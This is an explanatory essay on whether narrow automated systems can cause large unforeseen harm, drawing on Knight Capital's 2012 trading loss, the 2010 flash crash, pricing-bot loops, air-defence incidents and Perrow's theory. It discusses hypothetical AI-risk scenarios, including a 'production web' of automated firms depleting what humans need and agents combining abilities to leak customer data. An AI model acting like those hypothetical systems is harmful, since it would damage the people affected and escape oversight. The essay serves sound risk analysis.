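# Can powerful automated systems without general intelligence or goals cause large, unpredictable effects on society?

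## What the question means: power, autonomy, intelligence and goals

Automated systems trade shares, set prices and aim weapons, often faster than people can follow, though each can do little beyond its own task. On 1 August 2012 one such system, an order router at the American stockbroker Knight Capital, received 212 small customer orders and made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill them. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth billions of dollars and lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

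Nobody at Knight intended those trades, and the router had no plan. Economists, regulators, military analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether systems like it can hurt a whole economy, or widen a war, in ways that nobody foresaw. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but a fair amount comes from treating power, autonomy, general intelligence and goals as a single property, which makes a machine without general intelligence or goals seem harmless by definition.

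### Four properties

A system's power is how much it can change in the world, which depends mostly on what people have connected it to. Knight's router normally handled one per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares, but the same code on a disconnected laptop would have had no power.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) use "directness of impact" for roughly the same idea and distinguish it from agency. They point out that many factory robots are highly autonomous but work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making.

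*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions, one of which separates generality from performance. Performance is how well a system does a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches some chosen standard. General intelligence, then, is competence across many unrelated tasks, including new ones, while a narrow system handles one task or a small family of them. A narrow system can still perform extremely well. For example, AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is extremely good at that.

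*Keep the Future Human* (2023) sorts AI systems by autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A robotic lawn mower has high autonomy but little generality or intelligence, while AlphaFold has only intelligence. The scheme places transformative power and risk where all three are high. That may well be right for the risk that people lose control of an AI system, but the scheme doesn't measure power separately. Knight's router, which lost $460 million in one morning, would have scored low on both generality and intelligence.

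The fourth property, having goals, needs more care. The table gives a first placing of five systems.

| System | Power | Autonomy | Generality | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heating of one building | High | Minimal | None in the strong sense; follows a fixed rule |
| Program that sells shares in slices | As large as the order and the market access behind it | High once a person starts it | Narrow | None in the strong sense; follows a fixed instruction |
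| Pricing program that learns | One firm's prices, or a whole market's if rivals run similar programs | High between reviews | Narrow | Has an objective function, such as profit, and adapts by moving prices |
| Air-defence battery in automatic mode | Lethal | High: fires unless someone stops it | Narrow | None in the strong sense; applies rules for classifying and engaging targets |
| LLM agent | Whatever its permissions reach | Varies with its permissions | High | The nearest of the five to the strong sense |

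The slicing program splits a customer's large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them out gradually, because selling everything at once would push the price down. Knight's router did the same job. An air-defence battery combines a radar, a computer and missiles, and in automatic mode it can engage a target without waiting for approval. American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions through software as well as producing text. It is far more general than the other four systems and is included for comparison.

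The thermostat and the missile battery look much alike in autonomy, generality and goals, but differ in whether they control a boiler or missiles.

### Objective functions and goals

An objective function is the quantity that a program is built or trained to increase. A goal in the strong sense is an outcome that a system represents and pursues, finding new ways to reach it when the old ones are blocked. People easily confuse the two, as when they say "the algorithm wants profit". The definition of "goal" determines what counts as evidence. Pricing programs that settle on high prices have objective functions, so they are an example of harm without goals only if "goal" is meant in the strong sense.

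The reward used to train a system is different from the rule the system learns. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random in a room that should be at 70°F. It receives a reward when its choices bring the room closer to that temperature. Over many trials it settles on a rule, which researchers call a policy, of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. This rule doesn't include the reward that shaped it.

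*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the odds on the cheese are swapped, a mouse that learns of the swap starts going left and still gets the cheese with probability 0.70, while a fixed rule of "go right" now gets it with probability 0.30.

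By this test a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat machine learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy generally does not. The pricing program passes the test while it is still learning, because it will change its prices if customers start to respond differently, but it fails once the firm stops it from learning.

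Passing this test falls far short of having a goal in the strong sense, which involves something closer to the traits that Kenton and colleagues take from the researcher Richard Ngo: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing actions for their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. If a regulator caps the price, the learning program can only try other prices under the cap, while the firm's owners can redesign the product, sue, or lobby for a different regulator.

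Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system has goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20° has the "goal" of setting 20°, and a rock has the "goal" of rolling downhill. Formally, a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot reveal what a system is trying to achieve. Some further criterion has to rule out the silly goals, and the paper argues that the choice of criterion is arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a related argument that behavioural definitions are too permissive unless they are qualified, with examples that include a "cheese-craving stone".

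One popular approach, due to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to ask whether describing a system as having goals helps predict what it does. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies this test to a thermostat and finds a tie, since "if cold, heat" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. But for the network that picks moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the shortest useful description is that it wants to win, even when its look-ahead search is switched off and it only reacts to the board. Such a network, once its weights are fixed, would normally fail the test in *Discovering Agents*, so the two criteria can disagree about the same system.

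These arguments make it hard to treat goals as a plain fact about a machine. They weaken the practical distinction less, because an engineer can block a system's usual route and watch whether it finds another. The distinction matters for safety, and sometimes the lack of a goal makes a system less safe. This was part of what went wrong at Knight. Another part of the firm's software had registered that the 212 orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, which kept sending orders. A system that represented the outcome "these customers have their shares" and checked for it could have stopped when the orders were filled.

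### Large, and unpredictable

An effect can be large in money, in lives, or in how long it lasts, and being large in one way doesn't make it large in the others. Knight's loss was ruinous for the firm but small relative to the American economy. The SEC found that 37 stocks moved by more than ten per cent while Knight's trades made up over half their volume, but also noted that some other traders got better prices than they otherwise would have. Money that one trader loses in a market often goes to another, so reported losses tend to overstate the loss to society.

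An effect is large for society if it spreads well beyond the firm or crew that ran the system, and either does great harm while it lasts or lasts a long time. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US markets fell more than 5 per cent in minutes and recovered shortly afterwards, according to the two American market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010). Deaths cannot be reversed as that fall in prices was. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, using the automated Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board, according to an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication. Iranian leaders still invoked the incident decades later.

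"Unpredictable" is harder to define. In its weakest sense, it means only that the designers did not foresee the event. Knight's case fits that sense, even though the firm had chances to catch the fault. The firm stopped using a piece of router code called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005 staff moved the counter that the code used to detect when an order was full, and nobody retested the code afterwards. In July 2012 a technician loading new software missed one of eight servers. The new software reused Power Peg's on-off flag, which activated the old code on that server. Retesting the old code at any time in those seven years could have exposed the fault. On the morning of the failure, before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled".

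A much stronger claim is that testing the parts alone could not have revealed the danger, because every part works as specified and the harm comes from how they interact. A self-driving car may be safe among human drivers but unsafe among other self-driving cars, and testing it only among human drivers would not show that. This claim matters most to the question, but Knight's accident does not support it, because one faulty part was enough to cause the accident.

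People can also foresee a kind of event without knowing when it will happen, as seismologists do with earthquakes. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls to stop erroneous orders from reaching the market. Knight's accident 21 months later was the kind of event the rule was meant to prevent, though nobody could have predicted the date. It led to a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. When only the timing is unpredictable, limits and reserves set up in advance help more than better forecasting.

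### How a small error becomes a big one

In a feedback loop, an action changes the conditions that prompt the next action of the same kind. A working thermostat switches the heating off once the room is warm, which keeps the temperature steady. The rewired thermostat keeps the cooler on when the room is cold, so the room gets colder and colder. Markets contain both kinds of loop. Bargain hunters steady the market by buying when prices fall, but programs that sell when prices fall push them lower and trigger more selling.

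How far the price moves depends on liquidity, which is how easily an asset can be bought or sold without moving its price much. If buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at $10.00, someone selling 1,000 shares gets $10.00 for each. If buyers want only 200 shares at each of five prices, from $10.00 down to $9.60 in ten-cent steps, the last 200 sell for $9.60, and the price has fallen 4 per cent though nothing about the company has changed. Market makers, traders who stand ready to buy and sell, supply much of this liquidity and earn the small gap between their buying and selling prices. They can also pull back when trading becomes volatile, which is when sellers need them most.

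Parts of a system are tightly coupled when a failure in one spreads to another before anyone can step in. Knight executed an average of about 1,500 trades a second. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can only watch and interrupt, and a system with people out of the loop acts without either check. A supervisor on the loop who cannot understand a problem before the damage is done is effectively out of it. Knight's senior staff were nominally on the loop. They saw the position growing at the opening bell, but their screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy, and they could not quickly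 work out where the shares were coming from.

Better screens would not fully solve this problem. Automation moves people from active control to passive monitoring, as the essay in The Forge notes, and people who are monitoring are bad at catching rare errors and tend to trust the machine. The same essay reserves "autonomous" for weapons that use artificial intelligence to choose targets and adapt, and calls systems that run pre-programmed tasks "automated". This distinction is useful for lawyers and engineers, but it can mislead here because a missile battery that follows fixed rules and fires without approval is highly autonomous in the sense that matters for speed.

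### Why the question is live in 2026

General AI agents now exist, and the worries financial regulators have begun to raise about them would also apply to much simpler programs. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also warned of collusion and threats to liquidity. The committee's own assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The concern is correlated behaviour, in which many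 systems act alike at the same time. This can happen without any of them having general intelligence or a goal.

Much of the automation that acts at machine speed is still narrow, and the people who work most closely with it do not expect that to change soon. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders gave the risk of rogue agents as one of their reasons for this view.

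## The view that power, speed and interaction are enough

One answer to the question is that a system needs neither general intelligence nor goals to do great damage, because the damage depends on what people connect it to and which other systems it meets. Versions of this view come from sociology, AI policy, mathematics and computer science. Combined, they give the following argument:

1. People give automated systems the authority to act, for example to trade, set prices or fire missiles.
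2. The systems act faster than people can check what they are doing.
3. They interact with other systems that their makers never tested them against.
4. So large effects that nobody planned can follow, even if none of the systems is intelligent and nobody intends harm.

Chiodo and Müller (2025) conclude in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* that "simple, locally rational rules can lead to globally absurd or dangerous outcomes". This conclusion is an inference from empirical claims about authority, speed and untested interaction, and evidence could overturn any of those claims. The word "can" leaves open how often such effects happen and how large they get, and most of the serious disagreement is about those two questions.

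### Why people hand over authority

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that competition largely explains why people would give a machine authority they cannot supervise. This explanation is part of a wider division of AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, for instance faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended. A structural risk arises when a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. To identify structural risks, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the outcome would have been different if one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer can prevent an accident, but no one person can do much to change a structural risk.

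Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Timetables interlocked so tightly that European governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped to cause and widen the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the account is right, a technology with no intelligence contributed to a catastrophe while working as its builders intended. But ministers and generals made every decision, so the example supports the claim about intent much better than any claim about autonomy.

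Uber's fatal self-driving crash in early 2018 is a more relevant example. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they worried that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. The case also shows how the categories overlap, since an engineer who switched the brake back on would have saved a life that day, but the team would still have been under the same pressure.

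Armed forces face the same pressure, and there is no world government to relieve it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". The flash war hypothesis starts from the worry that armed forces will automate to keep up with their adversaries.

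Firms and armies have already delegated authority to narrow systems, as Knight's router and the Patriot batteries showed. It is less certain that they will keep doing so. The traders who told St. Clair in 2026 that agentic trading was a long way off were resisting competitive pressure, at least for the moment. If firms and armies kept refusing to delegate even when their rivals gained by delegating, the first step of the argument would fail.

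Critch and Russell (2023) take competitive pressure much further in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI that sorts harms by who is accountable for them. One category, diffusion of responsibility, covers harm from technology for which no single group is primarily accountable. They illustrate it with the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies interacted, and with a fictional "production web" of automated firms.

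In the story, companies adopt software that advises managers and later replaces them. Automated companies work faster, and they prefer to deal with each other because those deals close faster. Firms that insist on human workers fail because they cannot match the automated companies' prices. Eventually companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply one another in a closed loop that needs no people as workers or customers. People never agree on when to slow down. Once the loop has closed, the companies have no commercial reason to protect human life, and they deplete the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

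No company in this story sets out to hurt anyone. Each pursues a vague mixture of profit, size and status that its software learned by imitating human executives. But the story requires software that can do almost any human job, and a program that only sets prices could not run a cement works. The story is therefore a comparison case for systems without general intelligence, not an example of one. Its emphasis on diffuse responsibility can also be challenged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that dividing responsibility can produce good checks when each party's role and powers are clear, and Knight's failure happened inside a single, plainly accountable firm.

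Alex Flint, in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), tries to justify concern about AI with as few assumptions as possible and without appealing to agency or goals. Flint counts a system as powerful if a small change to it would have a much larger effect on the future of life on Earth. Courts, governments and financial systems are powerful in this sense, and all of them use people as "building-blocks". A court without staff cannot serve a summons. Google's search engine answers each query without human help but would stop working if nobody maintained the software and data centres. A Mars rover can do a few things without people, but it affects the future only through the people who study its data. AI may produce the first powerful systems that do not rely on people, and Flint thinks this alone justifies paying attention.

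Flint bases the case for concern, rather than just attention, on how quickly machines can improve. Engineers can improve machines part by part, which they have never been able to do with human minds. Systems with no human parts would therefore gain power within years or decades, and so would the people using them, at least for a time. Over the past ten thousand years human power and the risk of human extinction have risen together, so Flint argues that a rapid gain in power should worry us.

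No trading program or missile battery meets Flint's own standard today, because all of them need people to keep them running. Flint's argument does remove intelligence and goals from the case for concern, but it also places the danger in the future and makes it mainly a danger of people gaining power too quickly. The historical step is also weak, because it rests on a single long trend and Flint accepts that some rapid gains in power have made people safer. Flint also remarks in passing that the people inside a system often have no ability to stop it, which matters more for present systems. Knight's staff, for example, who kept the router running, could not stop it for 45 minutes.

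### Faster than people can check

Stopping a trading program can be slow even at a well-prepared firm. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe a case at Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. They and their colleagues interviewed people at 141 institutions and found that Tyler had gone further than the others in building reliable procedures. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that Tyler used, though the network provider had placed them well apart so that one would survive. Tyler's programs kept trading from a server beside the exchange's computers near Chicago, but the staff lost their fast view of the orders. They followed a set procedure and still took almost 30 minutes to activate the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders.

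The staff would probably have acted faster if the programs had been losing money. Even so, no committee can react nearly as quickly as the fastest trading programs, which respond within millionths of a second.

Automatic controls can act in time even when people are too slow, however. Nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down without waiting for an operator, and houses have safety switches that cut the power when they detect a fault. Chiodo and Müller propose similar shut-offs for algorithms, and note that only one of two interacting systems needs to have one. They suggest that a limit of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight. That limit looks too low, since Knight would probably have hit it on an ordinary morning, but a higher one might well have worked. The evidence that people are too slow is strong, but their slowness would matter much less if automatic controls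 reliably stopped failures without causing new ones.

Speed may not be necessary. In another of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a program that predicts whether a job applicant will be arrested in the next year. People with bad scores cannot find work, and some steal to get by. The police use the same predictions to decide whom to investigate, and the resulting arrests make the scores worse. The program is narrow, and this feedback loop could take years to develop. People would have plenty of time to check the program but might still miss the problem, because every new arrest would seem to confirm its predictions.

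### Safe alone, unsafe together

A small example of untested interaction occurred on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers' programs set their prices based on each other's. Chiodo and Müller recount that one program set its price each day at 0.9963 times its rival's, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times its rival's price, perhaps because the seller did not own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Together, the programs multiplied the price by about 1.266 each day, a rise of nearly 27 per cent. At that rate a $20 book passes $20 million in about 59 days. The book, *The Making of a Fly*, reached $23,698,655.93 before one seller noticed and turned the program off.

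If the two multipliers are *a* and *b*, prices keep rising when *ab* is greater than 1 and shrink towards zero when it is less than 1. With the first seller's multiplier at 0.9963, the second seller could have added only about 0.37 per cent to its rival's price before prices started to climb. Testing either program alone could not have exposed the problem, because it depends on the product of the two multipliers.

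This case proves only the principle. The absurd price harmed nobody, and anyone who knew both rules could have found the fault with a calculator. The danger arose because neither seller knew the other's rule, which is easier to fix than true unpredictability.

The same ignorance could do more harm on an electricity grid. Chiodo and Müller imagine several power companies that each control customers' car chargers and appliances, and each calculate that 2 a.m. is the cheapest time to switch them on. If they all do so at once, the surge could cause blackouts. This correlated behaviour requires no communication between the companies. British suppliers can prepare for the surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers put their kettles on, because they have the broadcast schedule, but nobody would have a schedule for the chargers.

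The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of systems. *N* systems form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. Chiodo and Müller use this to argue for registering and licensing important algorithms, since controlling half of the systems would leave only about a quarter of the pairs with neither system controlled. But the formula is a poor guide to the number of dangerous interactions, because it counts every possible pair and most pairs of algorithms never affect each other.

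Makers test their systems, but often in ways that miss how those systems interact with others. Min and Borch found that trading firms routinely test their strategies on past market data. Recorded prices cannot react to a new program, so these tests leave out how the rest of the market would respond. Firms also tend to expand a strategy gradually, which gives them some chance to see that response while the stakes are small. European rules require "appropriate" testing without defining the word. If joint tests regularly caught dangerous combinations before release, the claim that systems interact with others they were never tested with would no longer hold.

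Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the argument formally. For example, leaking customers' bank details requires the ability to read them and the ability to send messages outside the company. Two programs that each have one of these abilities can leak the details together, though neither could alone. Checking each program separately therefore cannot guarantee that the combination is safe. Spera, whose company has a provisional patent on the methods, concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied this kind of problem for decades.

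Spera also examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several software tools, and found that 42.6 per cent included a step with more than one prerequisite. Most such steps are presumably harmless, like booking a flight only after checking both the fare and the visa, so the figure does not measure danger. The paper's method is somewhat reassuring, because it lets a computer quickly work out everything that a group of systems could do, but it requires a complete list of which abilities combine to produce which others, and often nobody has one.

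Researchers find similar problems in groups of language models, which are much more general than trading or pricing programs. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warned that developers were building and testing AI systems in isolation, but added that groups of advanced agents were still rare. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that the order in which models deliberate can change a group's answer dramatically, and that early judgements spread through the group whether or not they are correct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the general point that "Alignment does not compose." These results suggest that interaction remains a problem for more general systems, but they are weak evidence about how often simple programs cause it.

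### Normal accidents

Two bad pricing rules can produce an absurd price, but a catastrophe requires something that makes a small problem grow and prevents people from stopping it. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how this happens after writing a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and he published the book *Normal Accidents* in 1984.

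The theory combines tight coupling with complex interactions, in which parts of a system affect one another in ways that no designer expected and that operators cannot understand in time. Either property alone is manageable. A university has many unexpected interactions but usually has time to sort them out, while a dam can fail quickly but in ways that engineers can list in advance. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, some accidents become unavoidable however hard people try to prevent them. High-reliability theory, a rival school, holds that well-run organisations can prevent accidents much better than Perrow's theory suggests.

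An event can be "normal" in Perrow's sense and still be rare. An Ohio University *Book Review* quotes him as saying, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recommended building systems from separate modules so that a failure in one would not cause the others to fail. Where that was impossible and the potential for catastrophe was high, as with existing nuclear plants, he thought society should abandon the technology.

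Min and Borch argue that automated markets have both properties. In the United States, shares trade on thirteen exchanges and more than forty other venues, where a vast number of participants follow different strategies. Programs monitor the orders on each venue and react to one another, and a change in futures prices near Chicago can move share prices in New Jersey within milliseconds.

Perrow also argued that safety devices can increase danger by adding interactions. In the flash crash of 2010, the New York Stock Exchange's public data for some stocks ran more than 20 seconds late on average, while the faster data it sold directly to firms was barely delayed. Many firms' programs detected the discrepancy and stopped trading as a precaution. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from a falling market. Regulators did not think the pauses played a dominant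 role, though some later researchers disagree. Min and Borch also blame trading halts for making the disruption worse, but they report that prices recovered after the Chicago exchange stopped trading for five seconds, which suggests that not every halt did harm.

An outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, in October 2025 is a clearer example of the point about safety devices. AWS uses software to update the hundreds of thousands of address records through which other programs find DynamoDB, one of its main database services. According to the internet company Akamai, two redundant parts of that software clashed because of a rare timing problem and deleted an address. InfoQ (2025), citing Amazon's post-mortem, reports that the automation then failed to repair the record. AWS says that for nearly three hours, customers and other AWS services could not make new connections to the database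 in its northern Virginia region. Redundancy is meant to make a system safer, but this clash could not have happened without it. The software was narrow and had no goal in the strong sense, and its power came from how many other services relied on it.

Still, Perrow's definition of a normal accident requires that everyone try hard to be safe and that two or more failures interact unexpectedly. Knight's loss doesn't qualify, because the firm left old code untested for seven years, and better testing might have found the defect in its software. The booksellers' programs don't qualify either, since neither of them failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies the theory to systems whose parts all appear to work as intended, and connects it with structural risk. This extension may be reasonable, but it goes beyond Perrow's definition.

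Perrow himself excluded most of the famous disasters from his theory. He blamed management failures for Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and Fukushima, and said that complexity and coupling only made them worse. In 1984 he predicted a major nuclear accident within ten years. Chernobyl followed in 1986, but by his own account it does not confirm the theory. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, Perrow (2010) also rejected attempts to explain the 2008 financial crisis with the theory, because key people in finance knew the risks they were taking.

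This leaves the theory with weak evidence for large effects. The flash crash of 2010 is probably the best fit among automated markets, but prices recovered the same day. The financial crisis of 2008 did lasting damage, but Perrow attributed it to people who ignored warnings. Research that Min and Borch cite suggests that about fourteen smaller flash crashes happen in US markets on an average trading day. That supports the claim that interacting programs regularly produce falls nobody planned, but most of these crashes go largely unnoticed.

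Such effects are therefore possible, since one real example is enough to show it. Showing that they can be large for society requires evidence about particular systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that anyone who applies Perrow to AI has to identify the interactions that would spread a failure from one part to the next. For a market, that means showing who stops buying when prices fall, and which lenders or pension funds take losses that would remain even if prices recovered an hour later.

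## The views that the harm stays limited or that the main danger lies elsewhere

Many people accept that simple automated systems cause accidents but doubt that these accidents threaten society. Some expect firms and regulators to keep the damage small, as they have with older technologies. Others think the gravest harm requires a system with goals, because only such a system would work around attempts to stop it. Still others blame people, either for using machines to do harm or for using them carelessly.

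### Ordinary safeguards

The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered the possibility that a single narrow AI system, one that is not an agent, would come to manage a service everyone depends on, such as the internet or the electricity grid, so that one bug or virus could cause a global catastrophe. He thought this problem was fairly predictable and that normal mechanisms would handle it, especially since many people distrust AI and doubt its robustness. He worried more that narrow AI would make totalitarian government, war between great powers or deliberate misuse more likely.

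Ngo called these thoughts very speculative and did not say which mechanisms he meant. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more specific in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can stay in control of it with methods much like those they already use.

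They regard keeping a human in the loop as an extreme method, because the person tends either to approve everything or to slow the system down until a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits before release, monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unusually, fail-safes that put a broken system into a safe state, and limits on what each program can access. When a task needs superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. They see narrowness as an advantage because a program that does one job and has access to little else is easy to contain.

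Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adopt new AI slowly where mistakes are costly. They helped list about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing insurance risks. Most used statistical methods that were decades old. One reason for caution is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch in testing. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

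The sepsis tool's faults are a good reason for hospitals to adopt such software slowly, but the case is poor evidence that they do, because hospitals were already using the tool when those faults became known.

Market pressure can also help limit harm. Uber's engineers had switched off an emergency brake before the fatal crash of 2018, and the company later had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise, which was also aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause both failures. If so, the Uber case supports both sides of the argument, because competition encouraged the engineers to take the risk and penalised the company for it only after someone had died.

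This kind of punishment requires people to know whom to blame. When a self-driving car hits someone, it is easy to identify the company responsible for the car. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that researchers still argue about which harms social media's recommendation algorithms caused, and that regulators have been slow to act. A market crash caused by interactions between many firms' trading programs looks more like the social media case, because each firm can blame the others.

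Another of their examples is the flash crash of 2010, which led regulators to introduce new curbs such as circuit breakers. Much of safety regulation has developed in response to accidents. This works well as long as society can survive the first accident, as it easily did in 2010. After a war, there might be no chance to correct the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics, so their case for containment covers the economic half of the question but not weapons.

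They make one more exception, for a company that becomes so large that its failure would bring down much else. Knowing that the company would eventually go out of business would then be little comfort. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys people's data. The failure of Amazon's cloud software in October 2025 was a mild, temporary example of the same dependence. Ngo's centralised grid would be a worse one. The two defences of ordinary safeguards therefore differ on this point. Ngo expects people to manage centralised services, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid centralisation.

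In 2026 they defended their position against the writer Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of AI's economic effects but thinks its unexpected dangers justify extraordinary government action. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, relies on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Early internet worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, did billions of dollars of damage. Society dealt with them through better operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs and payments to people who reported flaws, without needing to restrict access to computers.

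Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this was painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites and search engines. They do not expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly by default either. They describe schools, hospitals and power grids as under-defended, and the American government's record on resilience as "underwhelming". These admissions make their view more credible but weaker as a forecast, because they have shown that prepared societies can contain this sort of damage, and they doubt that the United States is preparing.

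Containing each accident may not be enough if there are many. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, warns that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and contagion. RAND is concerned with advanced systems and increasingly autonomous agents, but the same reasoning applies to simple systems. A thousand contained failures could cost as much as one large disaster, though they would be easier to insure against. Another rebuttal, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), focuses on the changes superintelligent AI may bring, so it has little bearing on pricing software.

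### Organisations that rarely fail

High-reliability theory gives a different reason for optimism, which is that some organisations do dangerous work every day and almost never have a serious accident. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organisations in 1984, the year Perrow published *Normal Accidents*. One of them, Todd La Porte, a political scientist and former Marine Corps pilot, arranged for the team to do fieldwork on two US Navy aircraft carriers.

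In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts wrote that the idea that accidents in complex systems are "normal" was well grounded in experience and theory. But they had found a small group of organisations that aimed for no errors at all and came close. They were studying air traffic control, the electricity grid of the Californian company Pacific Gas & Electric, and flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme of all the activities they had looked at. Psych Safety's *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* summarises a 1991 paper by La Porte and Paula Consolini on why this is puzzling. These organisations run technologies that are both tightly coupled and complex, the combination that Perrow thought made some accidents unavoidable, yet they are far more reliable than theories of organisation predict.

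The improvement can be large. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Better organisation cannot explain all of that fall, because the Navy had far more aircraft in 1954 and later aircraft and ships were better designed. The Navy also had hundreds of wrecks a year to learn from, all visible and none a threat to the country, whereas people who want to prevent a rare catastrophe have few accidents to study.

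Some of the carriers' methods also depend on having time to act. An officer watching an aircraft approach can see that something is wrong and wave the pilot off, but Knight's trades came far too fast for anyone to stop them one by one. Trading firms can still copy the precautions that carriers take in advance, such as careful testing and rehearsed procedures. Knight ran untested code, so it clearly could have taken more of these precautions.

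The theory has a more serious limitation when applied to markets. An aircraft carrier has a captain, and air traffic controllers can keep aircraft apart, but a stock market consists of competing firms that hide their strategies from each other. Each firm whose programs paused during the flash crash of 2010 was being cautious, but the pauses left the market short of buyers, and the same could happen in a market made up entirely of highly reliable firms. Applying the theory to a whole market would require someone to coordinate the firms, and only an exchange or a regulator could do that.

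### Systems that work around attempts to stop them

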